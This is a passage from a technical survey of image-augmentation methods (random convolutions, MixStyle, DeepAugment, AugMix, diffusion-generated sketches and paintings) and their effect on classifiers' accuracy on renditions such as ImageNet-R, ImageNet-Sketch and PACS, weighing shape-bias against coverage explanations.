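| Random brightness, contrast and saturation | 84.6 | 59.0 | 61.4 | 62.4 |
| RandConv with mixing | 86.6 | 61.7 | 64.1 | 69.7 |
| RandConv with mixing and consistency loss | 81.8 | 61.1 | 63.6 | 72.0 |

With the consistency loss, RandConv raised accuracy on sketches by almost 17 points but hardly changed it on art and cartoons. Xu and colleagues took the sketch result as a sign that the network had learned to focus on global shape. But a general improvement in shape recognition should also have helped with cartoons, which have clear outlines, unless their exaggerated proportions cancelled the benefit. Simple colour changes produced 7 of the 17 points.

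ImageNet-Sketch tests whether artwork is necessary better than PACS does, because networks tested on it train on ImageNet, which is nearly all photographs, while a network tested on PACS sketches has trained on real paintings and cartoons. An AlexNet trained from scratch on ImageNet reached 10.3% accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch with ordinary training, 18.1% with replacement and 16.9% with mixing. An AlexNet trained on SIN reached 17.6%. Random filters thus did about as well as 79,434 paintings, although the SIN network followed a different training schedule, starting from a network already trained on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues' penalty on local predictions had added only one percentage point to a slightly better baseline.

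RandConv also raised AlexNet's shape-bias score from 25.4% to 48.2% with replacement and 54.9% with mixing. The mixing variant had the higher shape-bias score but did slightly worse on sketches.

Xu and colleagues repeated the ImageNet experiments with ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch rose from 20.2% to 28.8% with replacement and 30.7% with mixing. On ImageNet-R, it rose from 33.1% to 37.4% with replacement and 35.8% with mixing. Mixing reduced accuracy on photographs of the same 200 classes from 88.2% to 72.7%, although it was meant to protect accuracy on ordinary images. Replacement reduced it only to 83.7%. Mixing narrowed the gap between photographs and renditions by about 18 points, from 55.1 to 37.0, but more than 15 of those points came from lower accuracy on photographs.

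In an experiment with digits by Xu and colleagues, most of the benefit of random filters came from changing colour rather than texture. They trained a small network on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, a collection of white digits on black, and tested it on four other digit collections. Average accuracy was 53.5% with ordinary training. Filters 1 pixel wide, which only recolour the image, raised it to 70.6%, and adding filters up to 7 pixels wide raised it only slightly more, to 71.3%. Conventional colour changes reached 57.0%. A random 1-pixel filter can turn white on black into dark on light, which may explain its advantage over milder colour changes. However, digits have little texture, so larger filters might matter more for photographs of animals.

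The kind of texture also seems to make some difference. Xu and colleagues pretrained AlexNets on ImageNet in different ways, then gave them all the same ordinary training on PACS. With art as the test domain, accuracy was 60.1% after ordinary pretraining, 62.6% and 63.3% after RandConv, and 65.9% after SIN. With sketches, it was 55.3% after ordinary pretraining, 69.2% and 68.3% after RandConv, and 65.8% after SIN. The art result fits the coverage explanation, which predicts that SIN, whose styles come from paintings, should help more than RandConv on art. However, the differences between SIN and RandConv are only 2.5 to 3.5 points, on a dataset with seven classes.

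### Exchanging statistics inside the network

AdaIN gives a photograph's channels the statistics of a painting's and needs a decoder to turn them back into a picture. A classifier computes channels of its own, so the exchange can take place inside it, with no decoder and no picture. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization with MixStyle*, paired each training image with another from the same batch, the group of images that a network processes in one training step. Where *x* is a channel of one image and *y* is the same channel of its partner, MixStyle computes:

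σ_mix = λ σ(*x*) + (1 − λ) σ(*y*)

μ_mix = λ μ(*x*) + (1 − λ) μ(*y*)

MixStyle(*x*, *y*) = σ_mix · (*x* − μ(*x*)) / σ(*x*) + μ_mix

The weight λ is random and usually close to 0 or 1, so one image's statistics dominate. *MixStyle Neural Networks for Domain Generalization and Adaptation* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) notes that λ = 0 gives AdaIN. In the earlier AdaIN example, a channel with the values 2 and 6 was given a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, so its values became 7 and 13. With λ = 0.9, the mixed mean is 4.6 and the mixed standard deviation 2.1, so the values become 2.5 and 6.7. The image keeps its own label. MixStyle is active with probability 0.5 during training and off at test time.

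MixStyle's effect depends heavily on the depth of the exchange. Zhou and colleagues tested it on a ResNet-18, which has four main blocks of layers, and measured average accuracy over the four PACS domains. Using MixStyle after the first three blocks raised accuracy from 79.5% to 82.8%, but adding it after the fourth as well reduced accuracy to 75.6%. By the last block, the channel means mostly carry information about the class, so exchanging them corrupts the label.

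On sketches, MixStyle raised accuracy from 69.2% to 73.8% with random partners and to 75.9% with partners from a different domain. On art, accuracy rose from 77.0% to 82.3% and 84.1% respectively, a larger gain than random filters gave. But the partners in these experiments included real renditions. When Zhou and colleagues filled each batch from a single domain, so that photographs, for example, mixed only with photographs, average accuracy was 80.4%, compared with 83.7% for mixing across domains. Most of the gain therefore depended on having several real domains to mix, so MixStyle's results on PACS are stronger evidence that it extends coverage from real art than that it helps without real art.

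Nuriel, Benaim and Wolf (2020), in *Permuted AdaIN*, used a similar exchange and also tested it on a network trained only on ImageNet. They shuffled each batch and gave image *i* the complete statistics of the image that the shuffle π put in its place:

*x*ᵢ → AdaIN(*x*ᵢ, *x*_π(*i*))

They did this after every convolutional layer, with a probability of only 1% at each. On PACS sketches, accuracy rose from 70.2% to 75.1% for ResNet-18 and from 70.6% to 77.4% for ResNet-50. With ImageNet training alone, a ResNet-50 improved from 24.5% to 26.0% on ImageNet-Sketch and from 77.1% to 77.7% on ordinary photographs. It also improved from 24.4% to 26.9% on a set of edge drawings, but the set has only 160 images, so this is a gain of four images.

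The gain on ImageNet-Sketch is small, and some of it may just reflect a better network overall. It is still interesting because the shape-bias score did not rise at this setting, and the network's features became more useful for recognising textures. Nuriel and colleagues explained this by distinguishing texture from global statistics such as brightness, contrast and overall colour. When they swapped statistics inside an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, the colours and general appearance changed but the fine detail remained. Permuted AdaIN may therefore teach a network to ignore the overall look of an image without reducing its use of texture.

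Nuriel and colleagues also tried random numbers in place of another image's statistics. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy fell to 57.3%, compared with 76.1% for ordinary training and 77.8% for permuted AdaIN. Random convolutions work without taking styles from real images, so the likelier problem is the choice of numbers, which came from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 regardless of the channel's usual values. If the standard deviations came from it too, about half were negative and swapped the channel's high and low values. RandConv avoids both problems by scaling its weights to preserve the range of the input and by filtering the actual pixels.

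### Colour, noise, blur and cropping

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked whether ordinary image operations could have the same effect as style transfer. They began with random cropping, an augmentation that nearly everyone uses. It cuts out a rectangle covering 8% to 100% of a training photograph and enlarges it to full size. A small crop of a cat may contain plenty of fur but none of the outline, so they suspected that cropping makes shape a less reliable cue.

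Crops from the centre of the image gave a higher shape-bias score than random crops in all four networks tested. For ResNet-50, the score was 28.4% with centre crops and 19.5% with random ones. But centre crops also reduced its ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 70.7%, which helps explain why random cropping is standard.

Next they added single operations to random cropping, applying each to half of the training images. Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount to each pixel, raised ResNet-50's shape-bias score from 19.5% to 30.7%. Colour distortion raised it to 25.8% and blur to 25.2%. Rotating images by quarter turns left it almost unchanged at 19.4%. Noise and blur both damage fine texture, whereas rotating a patch of fur leaves its texture intact.

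The effects accumulated when Hermann and colleagues combined the operations. Each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it. The shape-class column gives the percentage of all cue-conflict images that the network assigned to the correct shape class, and the last two columns give top-1 accuracy.

| Training | Shape-bias score (%) | Shape class (%) | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
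|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5 | 11.7 | 76.6 | 22.4 |
| + colour distortion | 25.8 | 15.3 | 76.9 | 28.1 |
| + blur | 30.7 | 17.2 | 76.8 | 29.0 |
| + noise | 36.1 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 29.8 |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7 | 29.1 | 73.5 | 30.9 |
| + operations on 75% of images | 55.2 | 33.3 | 72.0 | 30.4 |
| + three times as much training | 62.2 | 38.3 | 71.1 | 30.5 |

Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch rose by up to 8.5 points without style transfer or artwork. Accuracy on photographs fell by 3.1 points at that stage, so effective robustness rose by more than 8.5 points. The higher shape-bias scores also reflect more correct shape answers, since the share of images assigned to the shape class more than tripled. This does not establish whether the score is a good measure of shape use.

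But the two improvements came at different stages. Colour distortion alone supplied 5.7 of the 8.5 points gained on sketches, while the shape-bias score rose by only 6.3 points. The last two changes raised the score by another 13.5 points but left accuracy on sketches slightly lower. The shape explanation could still hold if the network was getting worse at classification in general by then and greater use of shape made up for the loss on sketches. But that doesn't explain why colour distortion improved accuracy on sketches so much at the start.

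A simple explanation is coverage. The colour distortion was applied to half of the images and converted each of those to greyscale with a probability of 20%, so about a tenth of all images lost their colour. Wang and colleagues had collected ImageNet-Sketch by searching for black-and-white pictures. Grey photographs don't look much like pencil drawings, but training on them teaches a network to recognise objects without colour, and the lack of colour may be part of what makes sketches difficult. This explanation fits the greyscale result on PACS, where sketches gained almost 5 points.

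Together with Xu and colleagues' results on ImageNet-Sketch, these experiments show that a network can become more accurate on sketches without the statistics of art. This rules out the narrowest version of matching coverage, in which a photograph must look painted to help, but only for sketches, which have little colour or texture to match. For paintings, the statistics of art may still matter. Hermann and colleagues also tested their networks on SIN's stylized photographs, where top-5 accuracy rose from 17.0% to at most 28.8%, compared with 79.0% for Geirhos and colleagues' earlier SIN network.

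## DeepAugment: distorting images inside image-to-image networks

DeepAugment, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced alongside ImageNet-R, randomly alters an image-to-image neural network and then passes a photograph through it. A random convolution, by contrast, filters the photograph only once. Neither method uses artwork.

### How DeepAugment works

An image-to-image network takes in a picture and returns a picture. Hendrycks and colleagues used two existing ones: CAE, a compressive autoencoder that compresses an image into a code and then reconstructs it, and EDSR, a super-resolution network that turns a small image into a larger, sharper one. When they work properly, both preserve the objects in the picture and their arrangement.

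DeepAugment disturbs the weights of such a network and also its activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. The operations include setting values to zero, reversing their sign, transposing them and convolving them. Simplified, the code in the paper's appendix does the following:

```
load the network and distort its weights
for each photograph in the training set:
    with probability 0.05:
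        restore the original weights
        apply a random subset of: negate, set to zero, transpose
    choose a random subset of activation changes:
        apply GELU, negate random parts, flip
    run the photograph through the network,
        making the chosen changes at different layers
    save the output with the photograph's label
```

The GELU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. DeepAugment uses each set of damaged weights for 20 photographs on average, but changes the activations differently for each photograph. Hendrycks and colleagues did not tune the list of operations.

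A simplified example shows how this kind of damage can change an image's appearance without changing its layout. Suppose part of a super-resolution network sharpens an image by computing a correction and adding it to the input. At a soft edge with pixel values 4, 4, 6, 8, 8, the correction might be 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, which steepens the edge to 4, 3, 6, 9, 8. If DeepAugment reverses the sign of the weights behind the correction, the output becomes 4, 5, 6, 7, 8. The network now blurs the edge but leaves it in the same place.

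DeepAugment's actual distortions pass through many layers and can be much more severe. Unlike a random convolution, DeepAugment has no fixed limit on how far it can smear an edge, so some contours may be lost.

Hendrycks and colleagues made one distorted copy of ImageNet with CAE and another with EDSR, then trained on both copies and the originals, about 3.8 million images in all. As in SIN, the distortions stay the same at every pass. Generating new ones during training was impractical because CAE and EDSR had to process images one at a time. Images sent through a damaged network as a batch would all receive the same distortion.

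### Networks with random weights

DeepAugment also works with networks that have never learned anything. In a variant called Noise2Net, Hendrycks and colleagues passed each photograph through four blocks of random filters. Each block adds a distortion to its input *x*:

Block(*x*) = *x* + ε · *f*_Θ(*x*)

Here *f*_Θ is a small stack of convolutions with random weights Θ, and ε, drawn between 0.375 and 0.75, sets the strength of the distortion. At ε = 0 the photograph would be unchanged. Noise2Net draws new weights for every batch and gives each image in the batch its own filters, so a photograph looks different at every pass and distorted copies don't need to be saved.

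The table gives ResNet-50's error rates on photographs of the 200 ImageNet-R classes and on ImageNet-R itself.

| Source of distorted images | Photographs (%) | ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | 63.9 |
| EDSR | 7.9 | 60.3 |
| CAE | 7.6 | 58.5 |
| EDSR and CAE | 7.5 | 57.8 |
| Noise2Net | 7.2 | 57.6 |
| All three | 7.4 | 56.0 |

Noise2Net's lead of 0.2 points over the two trained networks is about 60 of the 30,000 images, too few to call it better. But it did at least as well, so the gain didn't depend on what CAE and EDSR had learned about photographs. This fits the broad coverage explanation well, since a random network isn't trained to produce any particular kind of picture. It is also consistent with the shape explanation, provided that the contours stay recognizable.

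### AugMix

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, had already proposed a gentler augmentation. It sends a photograph *x* through three separate chains, *c*₁ to *c*₃. Each chain applies one to three random operations, such as rotating the image, shifting it or posterizing it, which reduces the number of colour levels. AugMix then blends the results with each other and with the original:

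*x*_AugMix = *m* *x* + (1 − *m*) [*w*₁ *c*₁(*x*) + *w*₂ *c*₂(*x*) + *w*₃ *c*₃(*x*)]

The weights are random, and *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ add up to 1. If *m* is 0.6 and the other weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the original photograph makes up 60% of the final image, and the three altered versions make up 20%, 12% and 8%. Blending adds variety while preserving much of the photograph's local statistics. AugMix also uses a consistency loss like StyleAug's, applied to the photograph and two such blends. It excludes noise, blur and changes to contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness, so that the corruptions in ImageNet-C will be new to the network.

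### The comparison on ImageNet-R

Hendrycks and colleagues compared these augmentations with several other ways of improving a ResNet-50. The table lists their error rates, starting with the lowest error on renditions.

| Change to ResNet-50 | ImageNet-R (%) | Photographs (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.2 | 8.0 | 45.2 |
| DeepAugment | 57.8 | 7.5 | 50.3 |
| Style transfer | 58.5 | 8.9 | 49.6 |
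| Larger network (ResNet-152) | 58.7 | 6.8 | 51.9 |
| AugMix | 58.9 | 7.1 | 51.8 |
| Speckle noise | 62.1 | 8.1 | 54.0 |
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 62.8 | 7.0 | 55.8 |
| Self-attention (CBAM) | 63.2 | 7.0 | 56.2 |
| None | 63.9 | 7.9 | 56.0 |
| Adversarial training | 68.6 | 25.1 | 43.5 |

The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix had the lowest error on renditions. It narrowed the 56.0-point gap between error on renditions and error on photographs by 10.8 points, or about a fifth. Nearly all of this came from better recognition of renditions, where error fell by 10.7 points, while error on photographs rose by 0.1. The network still mislabelled more than half of the renditions.

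Ranking the methods by gap would put adversarial training first, although it mislabels 15 more renditions in every hundred than DeepAugment with AugMix.

DeepAugment alone reduced the error on renditions by 6.1 points and AugMix alone by 5.0. Together they reduced it by 10.7, almost the sum of the two. The coverage explanation easily accounts for this, because the two methods produce different kinds of variation. If both worked by shifting the network's reliance from texture to shape, their benefits might overlap more, but two partial shifts could also add up.

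The shape explanation does not easily account for the result for AugMix alone. AugMix keeps much of the local texture that style transfer destroys, yet their gains on ImageNet-R differ by only 0.4 points. AugMix changes colours, through posterizing, as well as the position of objects, and its consistency loss may help in ways unrelated to texture. Still, the comparison makes it doubtful that the size of the gain depends on how much texture an augmentation removes.

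The self-attention results help show whether a network can get better at recognising renditions without seeing new kinds of image. CBAM, a self-attention module, helps a network relate distant parts of an image, which should help it recognise a whole outline. It reduced error by 0.7 points on renditions and 0.9 points on photographs. SE, a similar module, made larger networks slightly worse on renditions, raising ResNet-152's error from 58.7% to 60.0%. These results are only weak evidence against the shape explanation, because the modules make global shape easier to use but a network trained on photographs can still rely on texture.

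The benefit of more pretraining data depended on what the data contained. ImageNet-21K has about 14 million labelled images, roughly ten times as many as ImageNet, but pretraining on it reduced the error on renditions by just 1.1 points. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested ResNeXt-101, a larger network, after pretraining on about a billion Instagram images. Its error on renditions fell from 57.5% to 24.2%, whereas DeepAugment with AugMix reduced it only to 47.9%. They noted that Instagram contains many renditions, so the network had probably seen real examples. Their claim that augmentation outperformed 1,000 times as much labelled data holds for the corruptions in ImageNet-C, where the mean corruption error was 44.5 with augmentation and 51.7 with Instagram pretraining, but not for renditions.

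Neither explanation directly accounts for the gain from a larger network. ResNet-152 trained on the same photographs as ResNet-50, with no added styles or distortions, yet its error on renditions was 5.2 points lower. Hendrycks and colleagues inferred from the improvements with larger networks and with augmentation that both reduce texture bias, but a network can become more accurate on renditions for other reasons. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021) described ImageNet-R as emphasizing shape over texture. That may be a fair description of the pictures, but it doesn't establish which cues a network uses to label them.

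### Later reruns

The original DeepAugment network had three times as many training images as the ordinary one, so longer training might have explained part of its advantage. In *EasyRobust*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a new DeepAugment ResNet-50 for 30 epochs on the tripled dataset, which takes as many training steps as 90 epochs on ImageNet alone. The new network reached 42.8% accuracy on ImageNet-R, slightly better than the original's 42.2%, so the result does not depend on extra training steps.

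DeepAugment's lead over the other augmentations was less secure. The table gives the top-1 accuracy of three networks that Mao and colleagues trained.

| Training | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | SIN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAugment | 76.6 | 42.8 | 29.7 | 14.9 |
| AugMix | 77.8 | 43.3 | 29.8 | 12.3 |
| SIN and ImageNet | 75.5 | 42.3 | 31.4 | 59.4 |

On ImageNet-R the three are within a point of each other, and AugMix is now ahead, perhaps because it trained for 180 epochs. All three also do well on ImageNet-Sketch, where ordinary ResNet-50s reached 22.4% (Hermann and colleagues) and 24.5% (Nuriel and colleagues).

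On SIN, the network trained on stylized photographs recognises 59.4% of new ones, compared with 14.9% for the DeepAugment network. On real renditions, it leads by only 1.7 points on sketches and trails by half a point on ImageNet-R. Most of what it learned from SIN therefore seems specific to photographs repainted by AdaIN, rather than a general ability to recognise objects without their usual texture. Mao and colleagues likewise attributed the high SIN score to the overlap between training and test images.

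DeepAugment can also reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs. It improved accuracy slightly in the original experiments, but *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) reports that accuracy fell from 69.5% to 65.1% on ImageNet and from 64.8% to 49.3% on CIFAR-100. On TinyImageNet, another collection of small photographs, accuracy rose from 64.7% to 69.5%. Style augmentation did worse than DeepAugment in each of these comparisons but better on CIFAR-10, where DeepAugment reduced accuracy by 9.3 points and style augmentation barely changed it. The effect on accuracy depends heavily on the dataset and training recipe.

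Recent comparisons have mostly tested DeepAugment on convolutional networks. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* compares against it, but on corrupted small photographs rather than renditions. In the *EasyRobust* comparison, a vision transformer called RVT-S reached 47.8% on ImageNet-R and 35.3% on ImageNet-Sketch without DeepAugment. Transformers in that toolkit usually train for 300 epochs with several conventional augmentations, so the architecture alone may not explain these scores. They also don't measure how much DeepAugment would help a transformer.

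### Does synthetic robustness carry over to real images?

The ImageNet-R comparison was part of a dispute over whether robustness to synthetic shifts carries over to natural ones. Taori and colleagues distinguish synthetic shifts, which researchers make by altering existing test images, from natural shifts, which consist of unmodified images. In an early version of their study, they argued that robustness carries over poorly from the first kind to the second. If so, augmentations that help with added noise or simulated fog may have little practical use.

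The main evidence in the later, larger study came from ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Taori and colleagues compared models' effective robustness on ImageNetV2 with their robustness to synthetic changes, and found a correlation of 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial perturbations. Several models that did much better than expected on corrupted images did no better than expected on the new photographs.

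Hendrycks and colleagues replied with their results on ImageNet-R, whose renditions are real and unmodified. They also collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr. DeepAugment with AugMix reduced ResNet-50's error on these from 58.7% to 51.7%, although neither method was designed around the simulated blurs in ImageNet-C. Adversarial training increased error on both simulated and real blur. Hendrycks and colleagues found that augmentation had little benefit on photographs of storefronts and clothing, and they did not claim that it helps everywhere.

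Taori and colleagues then added ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and the DeepAugment models to their own study. On ImageNet-R, DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness of 10.2 points for ResNet-50 and 11.2 for ResNeXt-101. The ResNet-50 figure is close to the 10.7-point fall in error, so better accuracy on photographs does not explain the gain. The same models had some effective robustness on single frames from videos, but none on ImageNetV2 or on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings.

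Hendrycks and colleagues showed that a synthetic augmentation can produce a large gain on at least one natural shift, and Taori and colleagues showed that the same augmentation can do nothing for others. This is probably because texture changes in ImageNet-R but hardly changes in ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. The pattern is consistent with both explanations, that augmentation teaches shape and that it supplies missing coverage.

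Across all models, robustness to corruptions still correlated only weakly with robustness on ImageNet-R, at 0.35. Among models with interventions other than adversarial training, a group that includes the augmentations, the correlation was 0.76. Even within DeepAugment, Hendrycks and colleagues found that EDSR's distortions gave a lower mean corruption error on ImageNet-C than CAE's (64.0 versus 67.0), but CAE's helped more on renditions.

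Taori and colleagues also found that adversarial training need not reduce accuracy on renditions. One adversarially trained model with extra layers for removing noise from its features had an effective robustness of 22.7 points on ImageNet-R and a relative robustness of 5.7. This is difficult to explain by either form of coverage, since adversarial perturbations are tiny and look nothing like a change of medium. Mao and colleagues examined the first-layer filters of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and found that they responded much less to fine detail. They took this as a sign that the model relied more on structure and shape, but a model can ignore fine detail without recognising outlines.

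The corruption results slightly favour training on a broad range of distortions over training on a few that appear in the test. In Taori and colleagues' comparison, a ResNet-50 trained directly on four of ImageNet-C's corruptions (Gaussian noise, contrast changes, motion blur and JPEG compression) had an effective robustness of 13.3 points on that test. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, which avoid all of the test's corruptions, reached 14.2.

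## Generating sketches and paintings with text-to-image models

Style transfer and random filters keep most of a photograph's contours, and DeepAugment usually does too. A text-to-image generator makes a picture from a written prompt, so it doesn't have to follow a photograph's contours. Given the prompt "a sketch of an elephant", it can reduce the trunk to two lines or draw the head too large for the body. Generated renditions can therefore cover the ways artists change shapes, which Stylized-ImageNet cannot. However, some of the benefit may come from the real renditions in the generator's training data.

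### Editing a photograph or starting from a prompt

The generators in these experiments are diffusion models, mostly versions of one called Stable Diffusion. A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, it receives an image *x*₀ mixed with random noise ε:

*x*ₜ = √ᾱₜ · *x*₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The number ᾱₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step *t* increases, so the image gradually disappears into the noise. A network learns to predict the noise ε from the noisy image and its caption. To make a new picture from a prompt alone, the model starts with pure noise. At each step, it uses the prompt and the current noisy image to predict the noise, then removes a little of it.

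SDEdit uses the same model to edit an existing photograph, adding some noise and then removing it under a prompt such as "a sketch of an elephant". Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition*, describe the amount of noise with a strength *s* between 0 and 1. If full generation takes *T* steps, SDEdit adds *sT* steps' worth of noise and denoises from there. A strength close to 0 leaves the photograph almost unchanged, and a strength of 1 leaves hardly any of it.

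Suppose an elephant's pixels have the value −0.5 and the sky behind it 0.5, a difference of 1. With ᾱₜ = 0.64, the difference shrinks to 0.8 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6. Wrinkles a pixel wide are lost, but averaging over 100 pixels reduces the noise to 0.06, so the outline is still clear. With ᾱₜ = 0.04, the difference is only 0.2, and the noise is still about 0.1 after averaging, so the model has to fill in much of the outline as well as the surface. The same principle applies to Stable Diffusion, which works on a compressed version of the image.

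### How much noise the label survives

Adding more noise lets the generator change the style more, but also the object. Li and colleagues measured the effect on ordinary photographs using Real Guidance, which applies SDEdit with a simple prompt such as "a photo of cat". They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on small subsets of several datasets plus the edited images. On 100 ImageNet classes, raising the noise strength from 0.1 to 0.9 increased accuracy from 66.3% to 77.1%. These classes are broad enough that the generator could redraw almost the whole image and still produce the right kind of object.

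Bird species were harder because, at high strengths, an unmodified generator often returned a distorted bird or the wrong species. Li and colleagues therefore had to use a strength of 0.1, which produced near-copies of the photographs. With five photographs per species, these images raised accuracy only from 52.2% to 52.8%. When they fine-tuned the generator on the bird photographs, they could use a strength of 0.9, and accuracy reached 60.1%. In a separate comparison, replacing Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the newer version 3.5 gave sharper pictures but reduced accuracy from 60.4% to 44.7%, because details such as the colour of the head and beak were more often wrong.

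Yuan, Pinto and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Not Just Pretty Pictures* that SDEdit sometimes changed a dog's breed. This is harmless on PACS, where every breed has the label "dog", but it would give the classifier a false label on ImageNet, which has separate labels for many breeds.

Generating from a prompt alone avoids having to choose a strength but introduces other errors. Chen, Zhang and Romero-Soriano (2025) explain in *Augmented Conditioning Is Enough for Effective Training Image Generation* that a class name with several meanings can produce the wrong object, and that a prompt that doesn't mention a style can still produce an image in a distinctly different one. An unrequested style is a problem if the aim is to imitate photographs, but it could help a classifier that will later be used on drawings.

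### Training on one domain and testing on the rest

Yuan and colleagues compared generated images with ten earlier augmentations. They trained a classifier on one domain and tested it on all the others, repeating this for every domain. Besides PACS and DomainNet, they used OfficeHome and NICO++. OfficeHome has art, clip art and two kinds of photograph, while NICO++ has photographs taken in settings such as grass, water and dim light. The classifiers were ResNets pretrained on ImageNet. Stable Diffusion 1.5 edited each training image into each of the other domains with a strength of 0.75, producing three or five versions per image.

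The researchers tried four ways of writing the prompts:

- Minimal prompts contain only the domain and the class, as in "a cartoon of a dog".
- Handwritten prompts add variety, such as "a charcoal sketch of" or "a cubist painting of". A person wrote them from the descriptions of the domains, without looking at the test images.
- Conservative language-model prompts are the most probable sentences that a small language model, T5, produces from the domain and class names.
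- Moderate language-model prompts come from the same model, with some randomness to make them more varied.

The choice made little difference on average, with all four scoring between 60.8% and 61.2% over the four benchmarks. The language model did help on NICO++, where a bare label such as "rock" gives little information about the scene. It also made mistakes, such as describing a man working on a computer with a piece of art on it when given the art domain and the class "computer".

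With minimal prompts, SDEdit averaged 61.0%, compared with 54.8% for ordinary training and 55.9% for PixMix, the strongest earlier augmentation, which blends photographs with fractal patterns. On DomainNet, SDEdit beat the best earlier augmentation by 5.48 points. Its gain over ordinary training was 14.5 points on PACS, 6.68 on DomainNet and only 1.2 on NICO++, which has no renditions.

These averages include classifiers trained on drawings and tested on photographs. For a network trained only on photographs, the relevant results are those with photographs as the source. The table gives both the averages and the photograph-source results for ResNet-50, using minimal prompts where a method allows them. Two rows use other editing methods. ControlNet extracts the edges of the original image and generates a picture that follows them, and InstructPix2Pix is a generator fine-tuned to follow editing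 instructions.

| Added images | PACS, all sources (%) | PACS, from photographs (%) | DomainNet, all sources (%) | DomainNet, from photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 48.8 | 25.3 | 29.9 |
| Best earlier augmentation | 68.9 | 58.4 | 26.5 | 32.9 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 66.8 | 54.5 | 27.7 | 32.3 |
| ControlNet | 74.5 | 56.5 | 30.0 | 33.7 |
| SDEdit | 76.4 | 62.9 | 31.9 | 34.6 |
| Prompt alone | 83.7 | 72.9 | 40.8 | 38.2 |

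With photographs as the source, SDEdit beats the best earlier augmentation by 4.5 points on PACS but by only 1.7 on DomainNet. Generating images from prompts alone works considerably better.

The comparison is also uneven, because the prompts name the test domains. A classifier that will be tested on sketches trains on generated sketches, whereas AugMix and PixMix use no information about the test. This is close to a direct test of matching coverage, although Yuan and colleagues found that sketches from Stable Diffusion looked noticeably different from those in PACS.

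To make the comparison fairer, they left the test domain out of the prompts. Before a test on sketches, for example, they turned photographs only into paintings and cartoons. Average accuracy on PACS barely fell, from 76.4% to 76.0%, and they concluded that a precise description of the target is unnecessary. But with photographs as the source, accuracy fell from 62.9% to 57.5%, slightly below the best earlier augmentation. With sketches as the source, it rose from 73.8% to 80.6%, for no obvious reason. For classifiers trained on photographs, about 5 of the 14 points gained over ordinary training depended on generating the test domain. The other 9 can't all be credited to broad coverage, since cartoons and sketches have a lot in common.

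### Redrawn contours

ControlNet gives an object a new surface but keeps the edges of the original, much as style transfer does. For classifiers trained on PACS photographs, it was more than 16 points worse than generating images from a prompt alone. The two methods should have worked about equally well if unfamiliar texture were the only obstacle to recognising renditions.

The reason may be that a generator without a photograph to follow can draw an object as an illustrator would, with simplified or exaggerated contours. This fits matching coverage better than the idea that networks only need to stop relying on texture. Prompts alone also produce new objects in new poses, but that is a less likely reason because it would help with photographs too, and on NICO++ both methods scored 71.5%.

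ControlNet, which keeps the contours fixed while varying the surface, also raised the shape-bias score the least. Yuan and colleagues measured this in another experiment, training a ResNet-18 with pictures generated from prompts such as "stained glass", "mosaic" and "marble statue". The model's shape-bias score was 27.6% with ordinary training, 37.4% with ControlNet, 44.5% with SDEdit and 48.8% with prompts alone.

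Results for a larger network show that different renditions benefit from different augmentations. The table gives the accuracy of ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network with 198 million parameters, after training on PACS photographs. L2D is an earlier augmentation that trains its own generator to make the training images more diverse, without using prompts.

| Training | Art (%) | Cartoons (%) | Sketches (%) |
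|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.8 | 54.7 | 51.4 |
| PixMix | 80.0 | 62.9 | 62.3 |
| L2D | 80.9 | 66.8 | 80.0 |
| SDEdit, minimal prompts | 83.0 | 76.5 | 64.0 |
| SDEdit, handwritten prompts | 85.9 | 80.5 | 78.5 |

On sketches, L2D did better than either version of SDEdit, although only SDEdit trained on generated sketches. On cartoons, SDEdit beat L2D by 10 to 14 points. Random convolutions showed a similar pattern on PACS, with a large gain on sketches and almost none on cartoons. Recognising sketches seems to require mainly tolerance of missing colour and texture, which broad coverage can supply. Cartoons also exaggerate proportions, and a generator that has learned how cartoonists draw can provide examples of such exaggeration. However, these are single results on a dataset with seven classes, and they can vary considerably, as the 14.5-point difference between the two sets of prompts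 on sketches shows.

### Sixty styles for ImageNet

PACS has fewer than 10,000 images, so Yuan and colleagues could generate their additions in about four hours. At their speed of half a second per image, generating one image for each ImageNet photograph would take about a week on a single graphics card. In *Diversify, Don't Fine-Tune*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) generated up to ten times as many images as ImageNet contains, using only prompts rather than editing photographs.

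First they dealt with ambiguous class names. "Crane" can mean a bird or a machine, so they asked a language model for the possible meanings of each name, then used CLIP to choose the one that best matched ImageNet's photographs of the class. The prompt for the bird could then include "a large long-legged bird".

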